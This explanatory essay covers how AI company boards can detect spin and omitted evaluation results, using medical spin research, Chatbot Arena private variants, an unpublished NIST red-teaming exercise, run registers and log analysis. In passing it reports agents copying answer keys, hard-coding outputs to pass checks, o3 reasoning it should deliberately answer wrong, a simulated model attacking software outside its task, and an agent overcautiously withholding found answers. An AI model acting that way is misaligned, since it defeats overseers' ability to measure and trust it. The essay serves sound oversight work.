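No experiment on AI boards has tested whether filtering matters when the readers are experienced and know that management has a point of view, but medicine has some evidence. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify, for example by stressing a favourable secondary result when the main one showed no clear benefit.

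In 2014 Boutron and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how spin affects readers. They took abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, rewrote them without the spin, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians who did cancer research to read one version or the other. Readers of the spun version rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35), according to *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports. They also rated the trial's rigour 0.59 points lower and their interest in reading the full article 0.77 points higher.

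The readers seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the study, but their suspicion didn't fully protect them, and they still came away with a better opinion of the treatment.

The effect is modest, and the lower end of its estimated range is close to zero. The trial also measured clinicians' opinions, not their decisions about patients. Only two of the 35 reports in the review looked at how spin affects readers, and Boutron's trial was the only experiment, so its effect size needs confirmation. The setting somewhat resembles a boardroom, because experts judged a result from a short text. But the clinicians read a single abstract by strangers, while directors hear from executives they know and can question. This could make the effect larger or smaller.

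*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials without a significant main result and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 study of trials in a blood cancer, found spin in 25 of 71. The most frequent kind was optimistic language, which appeared in 20 reports and included calling non-significant results "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement". Only three reports omitted an outcome outright. These counts suggest that a checker should look closely at optimistic wording, although neither study tested whether spin persuades readers.

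The main texts in the heart trials were no better than the abstracts, so a full report may not correct a misleading summary. In those trials, however, the same researchers wrote both. An AI evaluator's report and management's summary have different authors, so comparing them is more likely to reveal a discrepancy. Roest and colleagues similarly compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's own reviews of the trials. Among 16 trials that the agency had not judged positive, they found three whose published articles contained spin.

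### A fixed page for the board

Managers have good reasons to use summaries. The two reports on the Hugging Face break-in total 128 pages on a single incident, and a board that had to read everything at that length would read most of it badly. A summary can also compare the outside result with the developer's own tests and explain what the company plans to do about it, which the evaluator's report can't.

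But that is an argument for having a short document. It doesn't follow that management should decide afresh each time what goes into it. The board can settle the headings before testing starts, like the terms of the contract, and can attach a one-page summary that the evaluator has written itself. For the running example, the template might look like this once filled in:

| Heading | Entry | Who fills it in |
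|---|---|---|
| Limit, in the board's own words | Half of 50 tasks solved within four attempts, safeguards off | The board's secretary, before testing |
| Result in the same units | 30 of 50 tasks (60%; 95% range 46% to 72%). Above the limit | The evaluator |
| Other conditions tested | Safeguards on: 8 of 200 attempts succeeded (4%) | The evaluator |
| Version tested and version for release | The same | The developer; the evaluator confirms |
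| Main caveats | One biology task may measure general knowledge more than the ability to cause harm | The evaluator |
| Not tested | Whether the model does better with more than four attempts | The evaluator |
| Management's comment | Customers will use the model only with safeguards on; we propose to release it and to test those safeguards again within a month | Management, under its own name |

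Management can respond in the last row, where its best argument appears next to the figure it addresses. Checking the summary also takes much less time, because a missing figure leaves an empty box.

The spun abstracts in Boutron's trial made clinicians more curious about the full article. That is a small reason to attach the evaluator's full report too, so that a director who is similarly curious can read it.

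A template doesn't stop an evaluator from softening its own page, and a board can only ask in advance about dangers it has thought of. AISI built its Astra simulation from incidents that had already happened, and it described spotting new kinds of failure as an urgent and open technical question. The template therefore needs one more box, filled in only by the evaluator, for anything it saw that the directors should know about but no limit covers. In Astra's case the entry could have read, "In some simulated exercises the model attacked software outside its assignment."

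## Finding results that were left out

Comparing a summary with the evaluator's report only catches changes to results that are in the report. If a result was left out of the report itself, readers have no other version to compare, and every figure they see may be correct.

Suppose the developer in the running example had also hired a second evaluator, which found that the model solved 33 of the 50 tasks. Suppose the developer then ended that contract before the second evaluator wrote anything up. The directors would receive the first evaluator's complete report and a summary that matched it on all seven points of comparison. Nothing in either document would prompt them to ask about a second evaluator.

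### Where to look

Somebody usually still has a trace of a result that was left out. The table lists omissions from smallest to largest, and the larger ones leave traces further from the report.

| What is missing | In the running example | Who would still have a trace |
|---|---|---|
| A test condition | The 200 attempts with safeguards off | The evaluator, in its full report |
| A run | A repeat of the same test that solved 33 tasks | The evaluator, in its logs; the developer, in its record of requests to the model |
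| A model version | An earlier version that solved 38 tasks | The developer's training team, and anyone who tested that version |
| An evaluator | The second firm, whose contract ended early | The second firm; the developer's lawyers and accounts department |
| A whole evaluation | A test of whether the model helps with fraud, which no report mentions | Whoever commissioned it and whoever paid |

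Many omissions are innocent, such as when a run crashes or results for an old version no longer matter. Readers can't judge whether an omission is innocent if they don't know what is missing. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely explain how developers chose their evaluators, so a reader can seldom tell whether another firm started the same work.

A missing test condition can change a conclusion even when nobody meant to hide it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI's report on its model o3 gave results for a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. After that report came out, SecureBio, which built the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct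 answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used and published before the recommendation, so it was hardly concealing the difference. But a board that had seen only the first pair of scores would have missed an increase in a dangerous skill.

### Reporting the best of ten runs

A developer can also get a better result by repeating a test and reporting only one of the runs. The bias this causes is easy to calculate.

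A model doesn't answer the same prompt the same way every time, so its score varies from run to run. Suppose the model solves 60% of the tasks on average, with a standard error of 3 points, which means that about two-thirds of runs fall between 57% and 63%. (The earlier range of 46% to 72% was wider because it also allowed for a different choice of tasks. Here the tasks stay the same.)

Now suppose the developer runs the evaluation ten times independently on the same model and reports the highest score, without altering any figures. Each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 64.5%, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The highest score therefore beats 64.5% about half the time. Its average is slightly higher, at 64.6%, because occasional very high scores pull it up.

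The expected highest score from a set of runs is above the true score by the standard error times a factor that grows with the number of runs. This factor is 0.56 for 2 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The expected lowest score is below the true score by the same amount.

| Number of runs | Average of the highest score | Average of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.7% | 58.3% |
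| 5 | 63.5% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.4% |
| 50 | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 67.5% | 52.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 10 runs, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about 3 points. The noise of the test matters more than the number of runs. With a standard error of 7 points, the best of ten runs would be almost 11 points too high.

The developer would prefer to report the left-hand scores for a test of coding or mathematics, and the right-hand ones for a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score lets it release the model. In the running example, reporting only the lowest score probably wouldn't be enough to meet the board's limit of 50%, because even the lowest of 100 runs averages 52.5%. But if the model's true score were 53%, a single run would have a 16% chance of falling below the limit, and ten runs would have an 82% chance of producing at least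 one that did. So directors should worry most about unreported runs when a result passes narrowly.

Running the chosen test once more and reporting the new score, whatever it is, corrects for this kind of luck. The new score will again be 60% on average, no matter how many runs came before it.

Repeating the test won't reveal the omitted results if the developer chose between different set-ups. Suppose it tried ten ways of prompting the model and reported the one that worked worst. Anyone who repeats the test with that prompt will get the same low score, because the prompt is poor. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the board needs to know which set-ups the developer and the evaluator tried.

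### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into a score for each model, and a 50-point lead over another model means winning about 57% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model there under code names, while the public saw a score only for the version the developer released.

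The researchers couldn't find the private models in Arena's published data, because Arena apparently removes them. So between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 matchups on the site and asked each model who had trained it. They traced 64 private models to 10 organisations and couldn't identify who had made another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, and the researchers found none from a university.

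They also tried the tactic themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They then simulated a developer that keeps the best of many variants. The gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box in the same paper.

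The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The research began because they thought Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers had confused a variant coming first by luck with one coming first because it is better. It argued that helping developers find the better variant is part of a benchmark's job.

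The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are closer than they seem. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, but the formula is an approximation that overshoots. The exact answer under the same assumptions is about 14, not far from Arena's 11. The large gains come from variants that truly differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the paper's examples, the best-scoring of 50 beats the average variant by about 47 points, and about 43 of those points reflect a difference in true score.

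So Arena is right that most of a large gain would be real, but that doesn't settle the complaint about disclosure. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped the point he found most interesting. If companies can drop the variants that did badly without publishing their scores, he argued, Arena rewards them for gaming the system and the public loses a useful signal about how well they build models.

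A real gain on the leaderboard can also mean little elsewhere. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena acknowledged that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Private testing may also give a developer data to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model partly on Arena conversations, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objects that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the improvement may not carry over to the live site.

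Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, published a policy under which a model that developers tested before release stays marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added that nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins, and that Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants an early score must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

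But Arena didn't adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private, withdraw them, and receive the results confidentially. Readers now have good reason to trust that a settled score isn't just luck, but they still can't tell whether the developer tested one variant or 27 to get it.

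When management tells a director that "the release version" passed, the developer may have tested nine other versions and picked the one that passed. Choosing a version this way is a proper use of the tests if that version really is safer. The board should still hear about the other nine, because a developer that needed ten attempts to get under a limit may have trained the model to do well on the test itself.

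### The red-teaming report that NIST held back

In the Arena case the public saw one score, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withheld the results of an entire exercise, which it ran with the organisation Humane Intelligence. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a story that WIRED broke in August 2025.

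One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written a report on the weaknesses it found and that the report never came out. The post points to the date, January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. The Decoder also describes the reasons as reportedly political. Both accounts come from people outside the decision, so the motive is less certain than the report's existence.

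Anyone looking for NIST's results could easily have mistaken a different report for them, and would then have had little reason to suspect that a second report was missing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot report from the same NIST programme, but it covers a different evaluation, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for scenarios such as meal planning and avoiding television spoilers.

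The omission took about ten months to become public, even though some 40 people had taken part. A company's evaluation may involve only four or five outsiders, all under confidentiality agreements, so a board can't count on a journalist to discover that results were left out.

A missing report is much easier to notice when readers expect it. In June 2026, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By August, Congress was asking why, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports. The reports had been appearing regularly, so people noticed when they stopped. A board can make gaps just as noticeable by asking for an evaluator's report on a fixed date for every model.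 But because the government stopped publishing all the assessments, readers can't tell from a missing one whether that particular model did badly.

### Missing bias audits in New York City

New York City has tried to force disclosure through Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary of the results.

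In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for posted audit reports and the required notices to applicants. The investigators found audit reports at 18 employers and notices at 13.

The researchers could not say how many of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law. The law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may think its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld it because it disliked the result. The researchers called this ambiguity "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether the law required one.

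Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which software selects one group of applicants, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases. The high ratios could mean that the software was fair, or that employers with worse ratios did not post their audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain about a missing audit of it. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which suggests that an inspector who knows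 what should be there can find omissions that don't show up in complaints.

The New York law covers hiring software and disclosure to the public, so its compliance rates are weak evidence about AI developers and their boards. But its weakness is relevant to them too, because the party under scrutiny decides whether it has to report and doesn't have to explain why it reported nothing. The city could have required every large employer to file a report each year, or a signed statement that it used no such software. An employer hiding an audit would then have to lie, which is riskier than posting nothing.

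### Does silence give itself away?

An argument from economics suggests that leaving out results should not matter much, because sensible readers will treat a missing result as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose a developer has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely, and can either show it to the board or say nothing. If the directors took silence to mean an average grade of 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would disclose. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 would disclose too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would also disclose. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and the directors know this. The others disclose without a law requiring it, because silence would make them look worse than they are.

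The reasoning is sound if its premises hold. In AI evaluations they often don't.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The board knows that the developer has a result | Nobody told the directors about the second evaluator |
| The developer can prove its result and can't fake one | It can prove that a run happened, but not easily that it was the only one |
| Disclosure costs nothing | The result would reveal a security hole or a trade secret, so even a good result may stay private |
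| The board knows which results the developer would want to hide | A high score on a hacking test is bad news for safety and good news for sales to security firms |
| The board reasons through each step and acts on it | Directors take no mention of a problem to mean no problem |

Ronald Dye examined the first failure in 1985. If readers think a company may have no information, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report.

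In a hypothetical case, scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, higher scores are better for the developer, and directors think there is a 75% chance that the developer has a result. The developer will then withhold any score below 33. Half of all silent developers have no result, and directors would expect them to score 50 on average if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The average for the whole silent group is therefore about 33, so a developer with a score of 30 looks better if it says nothing. If directors were 99% sure that a result existed, the developer would withhold only scores below about 9. Anything that reveals that a test was run therefore helps directors, even before they learn the score.

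US government reviews of new models illustrate the doubt that Dye described. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of these voluntary reviews, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive said his company had submitted Astra. When a developer hasn't said anything, readers can't tell whether its model got a bad review or wasn't reviewed at all.

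The second premise fails when a company can test in secret. The board sees a genuine result and knows that a test took place, but doesn't know how many others came before it. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a party that tests privately and then chooses what to show. She finds that the decision-maker is sometimes better off with hidden testing than with tests that everyone can see. A rule that makes all testing visible could therefore leave the board worse off. A developer that knows every test will reach the board may also decide to run fewer.

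Even when all the other premises hold, readers may not draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin ran the 1-to-5 game in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could show it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one.

In theory, the players who saw the numbers should have disclosed every number above 1. They did show the high ones, but they often withheld low ones and benefited because many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough when no number was shown. The players who withheld numbers mostly expected the guessers to make this mistake, and their expectations were accurate on average. The guessers inferred more accurately only when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

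The game was much simpler than a board meeting, and the stakes were small. Directors have more experience and can ask questions, which should help them. But the players knew that a number existed and that the other side wanted a high guess, and they still guessed too high. Directors often know neither of these things, and they rarely find out later what they weren't told, so they get little of the feedback that helped the players.

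A board can decide before testing starts that it will treat any agreed result missing from its papers as over the limit. The directors then don't have to accuse anyone of hiding something.

### Questions to put in writing

Specific questions are harder to answer misleadingly than a general one such as "Is there anything else we should know?", which lets management decide what is relevant. A governing body can send the questions below to management and, separately, to every evaluator it knows of, and ask a named person to sign each reply.

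1. Who outside the company has tested this model or any earlier version of it in the past year? Include government agencies, unpaid testers, and work that ended early.
2. How many times did anyone, inside or outside the company, start the test behind each figure in our papers? What happened to the runs that aren't there?
3. Which versions of the model did anyone test, and which of them does the company propose to release?
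4. Which tests, settings or kinds of access did an evaluator ask for and not get?
5. After seeing any result, did anyone change the test, the limit or the list of what to report? Who decided, and why?
6. Does any contract prevent an evaluator from telling us a result?

Somebody must sign an answer to each question, even if the answer is "none". The easiest way to evade the questions is to interpret a word narrowly. Management may leave out one test because it was a "pilot", another because it was "debugging", and a third because it was run on "a research model", even though that model is the release model under another name. The board should therefore define a test as any occasion when somebody ran the evaluation's tasks on any version of the model, whatever they called it.

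The board's auditor can then compare the answers with records the company keeps for other reasons. Payment records and confidentiality agreements show which firms did work for the company, and the list of outside accounts with access to unreleased models shows who could have tested them. An unpaid evaluator won't appear in the payment records, but it still needs an account or an office pass.

### The run register

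Questions asked after the event depend on memory and goodwill. A run register depends on them less. It is a list, kept as the work proceeds, of every test run anyone starts, including the ones they abandon or never report. For the running example, it might begin like this:

| No. | Version and condition | What happened | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release version, safeguards off | Stopped after 12 attempts when the server failed | No; restarted as no. 2 |
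| 2 | Release version, safeguards off | Complete: 30 of 50 tasks solved | Yes |
| 3 | Release version, safeguards on | Complete: 8 of 200 attempts succeeded | Yes |

Each entry in the register also needs a date, the settings and the name of the person who started the run. The director who reads the register mainly has to count the runs and check that each one was either reported or explained. Test runs fail often enough that a long register with no failed runs should raise suspicion.

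People can evade a register by keeping some runs out of it. For example, a developer could run the whole test privately, pick the version that does best, and only then invite the evaluator, whose register would accurately show one run. The register therefore has to cover the developer's own runs of the same tasks. If the evaluator keeps the tasks secret until testing begins, the developer can't run them beforehand.

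Someone could also fill in the register afterwards, so it is better for the system that serves the model to create the entries automatically and send a copy to the board's secretary every day. An auditor can then compare the number of requests the model answered with the number in the register, and ask about any large difference.

Evaluators can also misuse the column for what happened, for example by writing "server failure" when they stopped a run because it was going badly. Whoever stops a run should record the reason before anyone scores the attempts, and the evaluator should keep the partial logs so that someone else can check that reason.

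### Promising in advance what to report

A register shows how many runs took place, but the developer and the evaluator can still choose which ones to report. They can prevent this by committing beforehand to what they will report. Medical researchers now register drug trials for a similar reason, because companies had left unfavourable ones unpublished. Arena has made such a commitment for public models, under which nobody can stop a test and the score will be published.

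Preregistration is still rare in tests for dangerous capabilities. Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk. The checklist asks whether a report gives the number of runs, states what result would have disproved its conclusion, and says whether the developer registered that criterion in advance. None of the three reports stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusion, although they were among the most detailed that any developer had published.

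For the running example, a commitment could be short: "We will run all 50 tasks once on the release version, with four attempts per task and safeguards off, and report the share of tasks solved. If a fault stops the run, we will restart it once and report both runs." The board's secretary keeps a dated copy.

A vague commitment such as "We will assess cyber capabilities using appropriate benchmarks" is almost useless, because it permits any choice of test and any number of runs. A developer can also promise forty measures, so that a few come out well by luck, and put only those few in the summary. The board can prevent this by naming the one figure that will determine its decision. The developer can also amend the plan halfway through. Some amendments are necessary, for instance when a task turns out to be faulty, but each one needs a date and a note of which results whoever wrote it had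 already seen.

A commitment or register should not discourage unplanned testing, because evaluators find new dangers that way. A developer that expects trouble over every bad exploratory result will stop looking for new dangers. The board could allow the developer to register exploratory runs with only a date, a subject and a model version. The developer would have to give the directors the score only if it intended to cite the run as evidence of safety, or if the result crossed a limit the directors had set.

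## Disclosing the raw data

The directors can learn from a run register that the model solved 30 of 50 tasks in run no. 2. To check that result, they or someone they trust needs the raw data, which consists of the prompt, transcript, settings, model version and score for each test attempt. Which errors and distortions they can find depends on how much of this data they get.

### Five levels of disclosure

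| Level | What the reader receives | What the reader can work out in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table | "Safeguards off: 30% of attempts succeeded" | Between 15 and 50 tasks solved, which could be on either side of the limit |
| Per-task scores | 50 lines, each marked solved or unsolved | 30 tasks solved, or 60%, which is above the limit |
| Per-attempt scores | 200 lines, each with the task number, model version, test condition and score | Both the 60% and the 30%, and the likely result with fewer attempts |
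| Full transcripts with settings | Everything the model received, did and produced, and how the grader judged it | Why attempts failed, and whether the successes were genuine |
| Code and model access | The program that runs and scores the test, and the model itself | New results, including for conditions that nobody reported |

Readers can't calculate the 60% figure from the 30% success rate. They can calculate it from per-task scores, but they can't recover the success rate from those scores, because a task counts as solved whether the model succeeded once or four times.

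A reader can calculate both figures, and several more, from the per-attempt scores. Suppose the model solved 12 tasks once in four attempts, 9 tasks twice, 6 tasks three times and 3 tasks every time, for a total of 60 successes on 30 tasks. A reader can then estimate how the model would have done with only two attempts. It would have a one-in-two chance of solving each task that it solved once in four, a five-in-six chance for each task that it solved twice, and would be certain to solve the other 9. That gives 6 + 7.5 + 9 = 22.5 tasks on average, or 45%, and the same calculation for three attempts gives 54%. So the model would usually stay within the board's limit with two attempts and exceed it with three, which matters if the company is thinking of restricting how often a customer can retry. A reader can also see from the 200 lines that the model solved only 3 of the 50 tasks every time,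 so a drafter who wanted the model to look harmless could truthfully report a "reliable success rate" of 6%.

Readers need transcripts to interpret the scores. If the transcripts showed that a software tool had crashed in every attempt at 10 of the 20 unsolved tasks, the fair score would be 30 of 40, or 75%. If they showed instead that the model had found the answers to 6 of its solved tasks online, the fair score might be 24 of 50, or 48%, just within the limit.

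But detailed data from one run doesn't show whether there were others. If management hands over all 200 transcripts from the run with safeguards on, the directors can read every prompt and confirm the 8 successes without learning that the evaluator also tested the model with safeguards off. To detect a missing condition, they need to check against the register that they have results from every run. Per-attempt scores for every run are therefore more useful to a board than full transcripts of only some runs, if it can't have both.

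An outsider with access to the code and model could run the missing condition if the developer provides a version without safeguards. But the model may have changed by then. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere found that some companies replace the model behind a product without notice, so a later test under the same product name may test a different model.

### What transcripts have revealed

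Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) were building a public leaderboard for AI agents and wanted to know what its scores left out. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, they ran nine models through nine tests in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the researchers published all the logs. They examined the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour a person describes, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

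Some scores were too high. On a test of web research, agents found the official answers online in eight cases, either in a copy of the test on Hugging Face or in a paper. On two tests of scientific computing, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their program to pass the automated check.

Other scores may have been too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the tests, the agent met at least one obstacle that wasn't part of the problem, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused the failures, but a reader couldn't learn about them from the score table. The instructions for the web research test also said not to guess. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so cautiously that they gave no answer even after finding the right information.

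Agents also received identical scores for very different behaviour. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that fails the task and leaks a customer's credit card number. In the customer service test, some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

The most expensive discovery was that one of the agent programs supplied with the customer service test included real test questions among its worked examples, so any model using it had seen some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this in the logs after paying for the runs and threw those results out.

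Some of the same researchers later examined that test more closely in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The test has 50 airline tasks, and the usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would solve every time in five attempts. The researchers started with tasks that almost no agent solved, or on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They gave AI graders the full record without the official score, asked whether the agent deserved to pass, and then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

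Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will always raise the average, so the doubling alone isn't evidence that the tasks were faulty. The manual checks are better evidence, as are the findings of another team that had independently identified many of the same problems. But a search that starts from failures is less likely to catch faults that make a task too easy, so 40.0% could be somewhat too high.

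In a test of dangerous capabilities, faults like these and deliberate underperformance would both make a model look safer than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". A score table would have recorded only a wrong answer, without the reasoning behind it.

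Reading transcripts has its own sources of error. Anyone looking for cheating needs the agent's complete instructions, because an agent can only break a rule it was given. Those instructions may come partly from the test, the surrounding software and the model's developer. AI readers also make mistakes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, says that much of the knowledge in this field comes from informal experiments and anecdote. It leaves open whether an AI reader does worse when looking for several kinds of behaviour at once. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing an AI reader's verdicts with people's on transcripts that nobody used to write its instructions.

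Evaluators can disclose raw data only if they have kept the logs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that summary statistics aren't enough. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. The guidance tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any model that graded it, together with the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Evaluators should also label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. A board can copy that list into the contract with few changes.

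### How much developers disclose now

Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, cover what a test is meant to detect, how it is graded, which model version was tested and with what safeguards, how the model performed, how people perform on the same test, and what the developer concludes.

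The three reports were on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues judged each of 23 criteria by the report that handled it best. On that basis, the developers met 8 criteria in full and another 8 in part. No report met the other 7. For example, none gave a sample question or full details of how the developer had tried to get the best performance out of the model.

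The reports disclosed much less about any single test than one would expect from that best-of-three count. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19.

Developers also differed in what they left out, and some omissions change how a result reads. Google DeepMind gave uncertainty ranges for its virology test, which the other two didn't, but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini came out ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison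 is unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, a governing body would want to know that the model did as well as experts or better, which is a very different finding from an improvement on last year's model.

The three reports came out before STREAM did, so these results can't show whether the standard has changed anything. STREAM also measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could meet the standard fully with a badly designed test.

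A report could get a full score on STREAM without releasing raw data, by providing summary statistics, a thorough account of its methods and one sample question with its answer. The running example would need just one more line to meet STREAM's requirement on the success rate, and readers still couldn't work out how many tasks were solved. Kirgis and colleagues report that some public leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on software work, have begun to release logs with their scores. The researchers think developers should also release logs for the tests behind a model release, with restricted access where necessary.

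### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

Medicine offers the longest test of whether disclosure prevents distortion, because drug companies have had to give regulators their results for decades. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues studied 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. They compared reviews of the trials by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, with what medical journals published about them.

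The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. The other 36 trials had negative or questionable results. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive outcome, and presented only 3 as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held articles back or journals had rejected them.

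Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes in the table are differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs, 74 trials | 4 newer drugs, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials that the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Share of the remaining trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
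| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% rests on a slightly different count from the one in 2008, 4 trials of 37.)

Reporting had improved, but 8 of the 15 newer trials without a positive result were still unpublished or misleadingly reported. Companies published nothing on six, five of which tested a single drug, vilazodone. The other two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their results and used a different method than planned to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, and the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. For the two newest drugs, Turner and colleagues found no such distortion.

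They think new rules played a major part in the improvement. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to post results in a public database. But antidepressants were also getting much more attention by then through research, lawsuits and press coverage, and a comparison of four drugs with twelve can't separate these causes.

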